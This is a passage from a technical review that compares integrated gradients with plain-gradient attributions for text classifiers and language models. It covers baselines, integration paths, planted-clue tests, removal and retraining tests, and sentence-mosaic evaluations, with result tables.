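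| Dataset | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The datasets differ, but text length does not explain why, since RoBERTa has the most trouble with SST-2, which has the shortest texts. The possible effect on the average correlation is small. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so wrong scores for five texts in 100 can shift the average by at most 0.1 if the other 95 are accurate. With only 100 steps, about 40 of the BERT-large texts on AG News had not reached the 5% threshold, so any artefact could be larger.

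Two sentiment experiments suggest that approximating the integral with few steps usually changes the ranking little. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, raised the number of steps from 10 to 300 for DistilBERT on SST-2. The average completeness error fell from 8.1% to 0.7%, but masking the top-ranked 20% of words lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by about the same amount, 0.98 with 10 steps and 0.94 with 300. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, likewise found little change for BERT between 50 and 250 steps. These are averages, however, and Makino and colleagues observed that a large error tends to be concentrated in a few tokens. Such an error could distort Pearson's r, which depends heavily on extreme scores.

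Using very few steps is riskier. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which concerns a language model's internal attributions rather than classification, reports a difference in attribution similarity that was indistinguishable from zero with one step (0.06), but was 0.31 with four steps and 0.26 with seven. Krishna and colleagues used 500 steps on AG News, so this problem probably doesn't affect their results.

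### Zero, padding and mask baselines

The padding token, which fills up short texts to a common length, is a real token, unlike the zero vector that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend as a baseline. But Enguehard points out that its embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. He prefers the mask token, because BERT was pretrained to handle it in place of any word.

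*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument for a newer model trained with masks, and adds that models that generate text left to right have no such trained baseline. Even for BERT, a text of only masks is unusual, and a classifier may not treat it as neutral.

In the linear classifier from the sentiment examples, a baseline of zeros gives the words in "superb acting dull plot" IG scores of 1.1, 0.1, −0.8 and 0. If the baseline is instead a non-neutral mask token with the embedding (0.4, 0), each score falls by 0.4, to 0.7, −0.3, −1.2 and −0.4. The order of the signed scores stays the same, but "acting" now counts against the class, and "dull" replaces "superb" as the word with the largest absolute score. In a nonlinear model, the signed order can change too, because the path runs through different points.

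### Paths closer to real text

With any baseline, the straight line between it and the input passes through points that don't correspond to words. For example, the model never received the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token during training, so its gradients there may reveal little about how it handles real text.

Sanyal and Ren measured the average distance between the points on the path and the nearest real word. To reduce it, their method, Discretized IG, starts at the input word and chooses one of its nearest neighbouring words as the next point. It then adjusts any coordinate of that neighbour that does not lie between the current word and the baseline, and repeats the search from there. The score sums the derivatives along this crooked path, each multiplied by the change in the coordinate. The average distance fell by about a third for DistilBERT and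 RoBERTa on SST-2, and by up to 43% for BERT.

With a padding baseline, Discretized IG beat IG on eight of nine combinations of three models and three sentiment datasets. Annotators also preferred its explanations. But the closeness of the interpolation points to real words correlated only weakly with the quality of the ranking (0.32 on average). On IMDb with DistilBERT, a version that picked its words at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about 90% of the improvement in the log-probability test.

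Enguehard saw a different problem, which is that IG changes all the words at once and so passes through sentences with no clear meaning. His Sequential IG moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the others unchanged. The next table gives the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removal of the top 20% of words on SST-2, where a larger fall is better:

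| Method | DistilBERT: padding | DistilBERT: mask | RoBERTa: padding | RoBERTa: mask | BERT: padding | BERT: mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| IG | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Discretized IG | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Sequential IG | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Replacing the padding baseline with masks improved ordinary IG more than switching to Discretized IG did. With the mask baseline, IG beat Discretized IG on this measure in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard concludes that the lack of real words on the path matters less than Sanyal and Ren thought. However, in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another path close to real words and report better results on almost all metrics for sentiment classification and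 question answering.

Sequential IG succeeds because it is essentially occlusion with a mask token. Completeness holds for each word separately, so with enough steps a word's score is the change in the output when a mask replaces that word alone. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a text by the same number, which doesn't affect their order. Like occlusion, Sequential IG handles redundant evidence poorly, such as "superb" and "brilliant" in the same review. The test also favours it, since removing words is close to what its scores measure. Occlusion would produce the same ranking with one run of the model per word, whereas Sequential IG took about five days to explain 2,000 IMDb reviews for BERT.

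The baseline results matter more for agreement with the plain gradient. Switching the baseline from padding to masks improved IG's results so much that IG must have ranked many words differently, while the plain gradient of the same models didn't change. Agreement between the two methods must therefore depend on the baseline, although we can't tell from these experiments which baseline brings them closer.

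### The flat part of the path

IG is supposed to work because it collects derivatives where the output is changing. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues checked this on three ImageNet image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They split the path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its change, and computed IG separately for the rising part before it and the flat part after it.

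| Model | Position of the split | Size of the flat part's scores relative to the rising part's | Similarity of the rising part to full IG | Similarity of the flat part to full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The sizes are L2 norms and the similarities are cosines. The flat part of the path dominated the result although its scores added up to only 10% of the change in the logit, because its positive and negative scores were large but nearly cancelled. In a deletion test, the rising part alone ranked pixels more faithfully than full IG, and the flat part ranked them least faithfully. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also found that gradients from the flat part were low quality on images.

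The flat part of the path includes the input, where the plain gradient is computed. If the derivatives changed little within that part, IG would be closer to gradient × (input − baseline) than expected from its theory. Miglani and colleagues did not test this.

The effect may well be weaker in text classification. A token's IG score is a sum over hundreds of coordinates, so some positive and negative values cancel unless the researcher uses the L2 norm instead. The choice of class score also matters. Miglani and colleagues differentiated logits. In a two-class model, differentiating the probability p instead would shrink the gradients in the flat part of the path if p were close to 1 there, because it multiplies them by p(1 − p). Makino and colleagues' classifiers ended in a softmax, which may be why the derivatives they describe were close to zero along most of the path.

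### Large generative models

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious distortion in models that generate text. The paper compared IG, with a baseline of zeros, 20 steps and the L2 norm, to a method it calls Semantic Scope. Semantic Scope is the L2 norm of the derivative of the next word's logit, which is the plain gradient under another name. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 predicted the word "liberal" for a person connected with Columbia. The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", while IG gave much of the weight to the first few tokens.

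Near the baseline, where the embeddings are almost zero, the derivatives along the path from baseline to input were large and concentrated on the earliest positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest derivatives. The average of the derivatives therefore contained a great deal that had nothing to do with the text.

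They also tested both methods on LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which the model must predict the last word. They replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros or with padding and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. Larger falls are better:

| Model | Zeros: plain gradient | Zeros: IG | Padding: plain gradient | Padding: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
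| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.16 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.78 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These scores are only indirect evidence about agreement, but the gaps on LLaMA rule out identical rankings. The distortion does not appear in every case. IG was slightly ahead on both Qwen models, and its deficit on Gemma disappeared when tokens were replaced with padding rather than zeros. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, IG beat the plain gradient by 1.34 to 1.06 with zeros. *GrAInS* (2025) tested several gradient methods, including the plain gradient, on large language and vision-language models and found IG the most reliable.

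A classifier built on LLaMA could show the same distortion with a zero baseline. BERT processes text in both directions, so there is less reason to expect a bias towards early words, but BERT wasn't trained on near-zero embeddings either. A mask baseline avoids starting from them.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) addresses the separate problem of what an attribution explains. It argues that researchers should specify the model score, what they hold fixed, the output, the generation process and the features that can receive attribution. Most of these choices are already settled for a classifier, because it has one output and only the input can receive attribution. A generative model also takes its own earlier words as input. If it translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the explanation of "noir" may point to "Le chien est" or, if researchers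 hold those words fixed, to "black".

On 120 questions, integrated gradients gave 29% of its total absolute score to the words that OLMoE, an open language model, had already generated, and 25% to the question. Holding the generated words fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens considerably; the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.63. This problem does not arise in ordinary classification, where the input contains no words generated by the model.

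The effect of the choice of score does carry over. IG's rankings for the log-probability and the probability of the same word had a correlation of only 0.47. The plain gradient ranks the tokens identically for both scores, as it does for the logit and the probability in a two-class model. The difference must therefore come from the other points on IG's path. By the same geometry as in the attention comparisons, this difference means that no single ranking can have an average correlation above 0.86 with the two versions of IG.

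Nguyen also found that more steps do not reliably reduce the completeness error in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. As the input moves along the path, the model can abruptly switch sub-networks, which makes the output jump in a way the gradients do not capture. The median completeness error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the selection of sub-networks held fixed, it fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. A text classifier with the same architecture could have the same problem, but BERT and the LSTMs in the agreement studies do not select sub-networks.

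Even so, IG's rankings on OLMoE beat random ones for 91% of the generated words in a deletion test, and the completeness error was only weakly related to how well the rankings did. Nguyen concludes that completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful. For a classifier, too, scores with a small completeness error add up correctly but may still rank the words incorrectly.

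## Which method is right when they disagree

In the film-review example from Bastings and colleagues, the plain gradient ranks "eastwood" first for the BERT classifier, while integrated gradients (IG) ranks it near the middle. Nobody knows how much the classifier relied on the name, so we can't tell from this example which ranking is right. Two common tests get around this problem. A planted-clue test trains a model to depend on a known token and checks whether a method finds it. A removal test deletes the highest-ranked words and measures how much worse the model performs. Both tests score each method against the model's behaviour, so their results are only indirect evidence of how far the two methods agree.

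### Planted clues

Bastings and colleagues add tokens that never occur in the original dataset and use them to determine the label. In the simplest version, a text containing the token "#0" has label 0 and a text containing "#1" has label 1, regardless of its other words. In the "token in context" version, #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

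To make such texts, the researchers drew examples at random from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule. Adding these texts made the original dataset 20% larger. For the two-token clues, they also inserted single clue tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

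They then checked that the model used the clue. On test texts that all contained a clue, the models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were right half the time, which is chance level. The rest of the text therefore didn't help predict the label, so a faithful method should rank the clue highest. Learning the clues lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

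The experiment used a bidirectional LSTM and BERT-base on SST-2, IMDb and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). The table shows precision, the share of clue tokens that a method ranked at the top (first place for a single token, the first two for a pair). The mean rank, in brackets, is how far down the ranking one has to go on average to find the whole clue, so the best value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. The plain gradient is reduced with the L2 norm, and IG uses logits and 100 steps.

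| Dataset and clue | LSTM: plain gradient | LSTM: IG, zeros | BERT: plain gradient | BERT: IG, zeros | BERT: IG, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.95 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.29 (16) | 0.71 (2) |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.50 (11) | 0.72 (11) | 0.99 (2) | 0.58 (17) | 0.58 (13) |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.51 (15) | 0.83 (6) | 1.00 (2) | 0.31 (24) | 0.71 (6) |
| IMDb, single token | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.59 (105) | 0.99 (1) |
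| IMDb, token in context | 0.50 (22) | 0.67 (118) | 0.87 (2) | 0.35 (213) | 0.62 (110) |
| IMDb, ordered pair | 0.52 (50) | 0.80 (97) | 0.96 (2) | 0.50 (190) | 0.61 (82) |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.37 (2) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.41 (33) | 0.69 (4) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.54 (26) | 0.95 (3) | 0.99 (2) | 0.43 (88) | 0.50 (63) |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.56 (13) | 0.95 (3) | 1.00 (2) | 0.47 (69) | 0.47 (40) |

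Which method is more precise depends on the model and hardly at all on the dataset. On the LSTM, IG is ahead in eight of the nine rows. On BERT, the plain gradient beats both versions of IG in eight rows and ties with the mask version in the ninth. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

The plain gradient's precision of about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-token clues means that it typically found one token of the pair and missed the other. On the IMDb reviews, IG placed more of the clue tokens at the top, but the plain gradient had the better mean rank because the tokens IG missed were usually far down its ranking. A reader going down the list would therefore have found the whole clue sooner with the plain gradient.

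No baseline for integrated gradients (IG) was best in every case. On BERT, a padding baseline gave IG its highest precision for a single token on SST-2 (0.79) and its lowest for an ordered pair (0.14). Differentiating probabilities instead of logits lowered the precision of IG with a mask baseline from 0.69 to 0.27 for single tokens on Toxicity. The plain gradient gave the same results on BERT with the L1 and L2 norms.

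### Clues at the bottom of the ranking

On BERT, IG with a baseline of zeros ranked the clue first in 29% of the texts for single tokens on SST-2, and the clue's mean rank was 16. In the other 71%, its mean rank must therefore have been about (16 − 0.29)/0.71, or 22. The sentences average only about 20 tokens, or slightly more in BERT's word pieces, so the clue was usually at or near the bottom in those texts. IG must have given it a strongly negative score there rather than a score near zero, as if the clue counted against the label that it had in fact decided.

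Ranking by absolute scores would probably have brought most of these clues to the top. The mask baseline also largely solved the problem, because clues that did not rank first ranked about fourth on average.

The same calculation explains why the plain gradient fails on BERT when one averages the signed derivatives instead of taking their norm. The clue still has the most extreme score, but the sign of that score is close to arbitrary. Precision for single tokens on SST-2 falls from 0.99 to 0.41, and in the remaining texts the clue ranks about 20th on average. Bastings and colleagues think signed averaging explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used it for both gradients and IG in 2021, found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

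### How often the two methods share a top token

The single-token results also put narrow limits on how often the plain gradient and IG ranked the same token first. If one method puts the clue first in a share a of the texts and the other in a share b, their top tokens must match in a share between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. On Toxicity with the LSTM, for example, IG put the clue first in essentially every text and the plain gradient did so in 37%, so their top tokens matched in about 37%.

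| Model and baseline for IG | SST-2 | IMDb | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, zeros | 95% | 99% | 37% |
| BERT, zeros | 28–30% | 58–60% | 40–42% |
| BERT, masks | 70–72% | 98–100% | 68–70% |

These percentages are calculated from Bastings and colleagues' rounded figures, so they could be off by a point or so. The baseline can matter as much as the model. On SST-2, changing the baseline from zeros to masks raises the share of texts on which integrated gradients agrees with the plain gradient for BERT from under a third to more than two-thirds. Agreement should be easy on these texts because a single token decides the label, and the figures don't measure whether the methods rank the other words in the same order.

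### What planted clues cannot show

A planted clue determines the label by itself, which real words seldom do. The test therefore cannot show whether a method correctly ranks several words that each contribute a little, or whether it distinguishes words that favour a class from words that count against it. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, consider planted clues the most valid of the earlier tests, but object that a model may behave very differently on texts with such a clue than on texts without one.

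BERT also learned the clue tokens' embeddings only during training for the task. IG multiplies derivatives by the distance between the embedding and the baseline, so unusual embeddings could affect its scores in ways that ordinary words would not. Bastings and colleagues did not examine this, and their results come from one trained copy of each model.

The test shows that if BERT relied entirely on one token, the gradient norm would almost certainly rank that token first. But it doesn't measure how often the model relied on the top-ranked token, because some token ranks first in every text, even when no word is decisive. A developer who sees "eastwood" ranked first therefore has reason to investigate the name, for instance by replacing it with other names, but not proof that the classifier depends on it.

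### Removing words and retraining

Removal tests check a method's ranking of real words by replacing the top-ranked ones with mask tokens. If those words mattered, masking them should hurt the model's performance more than masking random words does.

The standard objection is that a text full of masks is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's accuracy may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing words carried little information, and a method could then score well by choosing words whose removal disrupts the model. In 2019, working on images, Hooker and colleagues addressed this by removing the supposedly important parts from both the training and test data and training a new model. The new model learns to ignore the gaps and use any information that remains, so if it still performs badly, the removed parts must have carried information needed for the task.

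Retraining can make a faithful method look unfaithful when the evidence is redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful method might rank "great" first because the original model used that word. A model retrained with "great" masked can use "liked" instead and remain accurate, which wrongly suggests that "great" didn't matter to the original model.

Madsen and colleagues therefore mask the top 10% of the tokens, retrain, compute new attributions from the retrained model, and repeat with the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, the new model relies on "liked", so a faithful method ranks "liked" highly and it is masked next. Recomputing the attributions made a large difference on hospital records, which are repetitive. In the diabetes detection task, the plain gradient beat random masking only when the researchers recomputed it after each step.

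One number summarises each result. Suppose a model scores 90% on full texts, 70% with a random half of the words masked, and 50% with every word masked. If masking the half chosen by some method lowers the model's score to 55%, the area between the random curve and the method's curve is 7.5. The area between the random curve and the 50% floor is 20, so the method scores 7.5/20, or 37.5%. A method that does no better than random scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

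The plain gradient in this experiment is slightly unusual. Madsen and colleagues differentiate with respect to the one-hot vector and take the L2 norm over the whole vocabulary, so the score reflects how strongly the output would respond to mixing in any other word at that position. For IG they use a baseline of zeros and 50 steps. The table gives the averages over five training runs for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa-base:

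| Dataset | LSTM: plain gradient | LSTM: IG | RoBERTa: plain gradient | RoBERTa: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 (artificial questions) | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
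| bAbI-2 (artificial questions) | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial questions) | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

The bAbI tasks consist of questions that a program can answer from one, two or three sentences of a short artificial story. The 95% confidence intervals are clearly separated in 12 of the 16 comparisons. IG does better in five of those 12, and the plain gradient does better in seven.

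Here the better method depends mainly on the dataset. IG does better on both sentiment datasets with both models, while the plain gradient has the higher average on Diabetes and all three bAbI tasks with both models. Only SNLI clearly reverses when the model changes. The SNLI figures need care because Madsen and colleagues masked only one sentence of each pair. The LSTM could still score 67% from the other sentence alone, compared with 78% on the full pair, so the −13.9 represents a small loss within a range of only 11 points.

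Madsen and colleagues conclude that IG is rarely worth the extra computing time. With RoBERTa on IMDb, their experiment took over two hours with IG and ten minutes with the plain gradient. Their conclusion seems too broad for sentiment, where IG did better in all four comparisons. Zafar and colleagues, who used a deletion test without retraining, also found that IG did better than the plain gradient on SST-2 and IMDb for every model they tried.

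### Why removal and planted clues disagree about sentiment

On sentiment data, the plain gradient easily beats IG at finding planted clues in BERT, but IG does better in the retraining test on RoBERTa, which has nearly the same architecture. This may be partly because signed IG distinguishes evidence for a label from evidence against it, while the gradient norm does not. In a real review such as "charming overlong film", the gradient norm ranks both "charming" and "overlong" highly, so the test soon masks the criticism along with the praise. With signed IG, the test masks "charming" first and leaves "overlong", which pulls the remaining text towards the wrong label. Texts with planted clues don't have this conflict, because a single token or pair of tokens determines the label.

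However, signs can't be the whole explanation. Gradient × input is also signed, and on RoBERTa it scored below the plain gradient on both sentiment datasets (18.6 on SST and 16.9 on IMDb). On the LSTM, it scored far above the plain gradient (28.0 and 28.4).

Signed scores can also put IG at a disadvantage. Madsen and colleagues compute attributions for the correct label, and masking words by signed scores can leak that label to the retrained model. For example, if "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the retrained model can learn this. They report that the leakage is particularly visible for RoBERTa on bAbI-3, where accuracy rises slightly at 60% masking, and that it can only make a method look worse than it is. It probably affects signed scores more than gradient norms, since a norm selects both words that count for the label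 and words that count against it. The test itself may therefore cause some of IG's poor results.

The retraining test also cannot show whether the explanation of one particular model is faithful, because each retraining produces a new model. It evaluates a method only for an architecture and a task. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* avoids this problem by including masked texts in the original training. Masked inputs then resemble the model's training data, so researchers can apply the step-by-step removal test to that same model without retraining.

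### Removal without retraining

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) masked words in steps of 10% without retraining. They ran BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (which detects patterns in short runs of words) on e-SNLI, film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. They did not test IG, so their results bear on it only indirectly, through gradient × input.

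The table shows the area under the curve of BERT's performance as masking increases. A lower figure means that performance fell sooner.

| Score | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Plain gradient, signed mean | 53.4 | 67.7 | 57.6 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, signed mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

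The paper labels the third row guided backpropagation, which should be identical to the plain gradient on BERT, as in Zaman and Belinkov's inference experiments. The L2 scores support this, since they are the same for both methods on e-SNLI and nearly the same on the other tasks. The scores that Atanasova and colleagues label as the mean of the plain gradient almost equal its L2 scores, so they were probably means of absolute values.

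On e-SNLI and the tweets, how each token's values were reduced to a single score mattered far more than whether they were multiplied by the input. Both methods did well with a norm and about as badly as random with a signed mean. With BERT, even the norms did no better than random on the film reviews. The plain gradient's norm beat signed gradient × input in all six comparisons on the other two networks.

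This is the opposite of the retraining result for LSTMs on sentiment, where signed gradient × input was far ahead of the gradient norm. The datasets and networks differ, but the unnatural inputs created by masking may also explain the reversal. The gradient norm is large for words to which the model is sensitive in any direction. Masking those words may disrupt the predictions of a model that has never seen such texts, while a retrained model would adapt and lose only the information that the words carried. No one has run both tests on the same models to check.

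*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* addresses the problem of unnatural inputs with less computation. Its DiffID score is the result of adding the top-ranked tokens to an empty text minus the result of deleting them from the full text. If the damaged texts shift the model's confidence by the same amount in both tests, the shift cancels out. A shift that differs between sparse and nearly complete texts would not fully cancel.

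In this 2026 experiment, IG scored higher than gradient × input in three of four settings: BERT-base on SST-2 and on IMDb, and DistilBERT on SST-2 (0.272 against 0.238). With BERT-large on IMDb, gradient × input beat IG and every alternative path the paper tried, so IG's advantage on sentiment may not extend to larger models. The text experiment did not include the plain gradient, and the strong effect of the reduction on BERT is a reason not to use gradient × input as a substitute for it.

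### Mixed sentences

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) join sentences of different classes into one text, called a mosaic, instead of planting tokens or removing words. They then check whether a method gives positive scores to the sentences of the class it is explaining and negative scores to the rest. The mosaics contain four sentences for SST-2 and Emotion (a set of tweets in six emotion classes) and two for IMDb. All the sentences come from texts that the model classifies correctly on their own.

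The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that has the right sign for its sentence, after dividing each sentence's attributions by the sentence's length. Attributions of random size and sign would score about 0.5. As a check, the researchers ran IG on an untrained network, and it scored 0.51.

On DistilBERT, IG with an unknown-word token as the baseline scored 0.918 on SST-2, 0.830 on IMDb and 0.943 on Emotion. LIME was slightly better on IMDb, at 0.852, and worse on the other two. The plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP all scored close to 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues conclude that IG is the best method overall, but Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple clues in BERT.

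The main reason for the difference is that TextFocus depends on signs. Take a mosaic of the fragments "superb acting" and "dull plot", and suppose that two methods give the words scores of exactly the same size:

| Method | superb | acting | dull | plot | TextFocus for "positive" | TextFocus for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Norms | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

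For the class "negative", the signed scores change sign but the norms stay the same. Both methods agree perfectly on how much each word matters, but the norms do little better than chance for one class and worse than chance for the other. If a method gives the same positive scores for both classes, its two results for a mosaic add up to 1. The researchers calculate a result for every class in each mosaic, so on a two-class task a gradient norm would average 0.5, no matter how accurately it found the important words.

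Mariotti and colleagues avoided norms for this reason and averaged the signed derivatives, although one passage in their paper calls the method "Gradient L2". Averaging gives the plain gradient a sign that isn't meaningful, so a score near 0.5 was to be expected whether they averaged or took the norm. The sign of gradient × input is meaningful in theory, so its failure is more informative. Signed gradient × input also did poorly on BERT in the planted-clue test and in the masking test of Atanasova and colleagues.

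The verdicts also conflict less when the reduction is the same. In the planted-clue experiment on BERT, IG with a mask baseline and logits has higher precision than the plain gradient reduced with a signed mean, for all nine combinations of dataset and clue. Reducing the plain gradient with the L2 norm instead reverses this result, but the L2 norm cannot raise a method's TextFocus score.

The studies also used different baselines. Mariotti and colleagues tried five special tokens as baselines for IG, and all five worked quite well. They did not try the zero baseline, with which IG did so badly on BERT's planted clues.

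TextFocus also requires less precision about words. A method that scored "acting" as highly as "superb" in the phrase "superb acting" would lose no points, while in a planted-clue test it has to rank one exact token first. A faithful method can lose points on TextFocus if a sentence contains evidence for both classes, as when a favourable review criticises the ending. Mosaics are unusual inputs, since few real reviews alternate between praise and condemnation of unrelated films. To check for one possible effect of this, the researchers repeated a single SST-2 sentence several times in a mosaic and found that IG ranked its words much the same way in each position. That test did not mix classes, but in another they swapped the order of sentences in mixed mosaics and saw no significant change.
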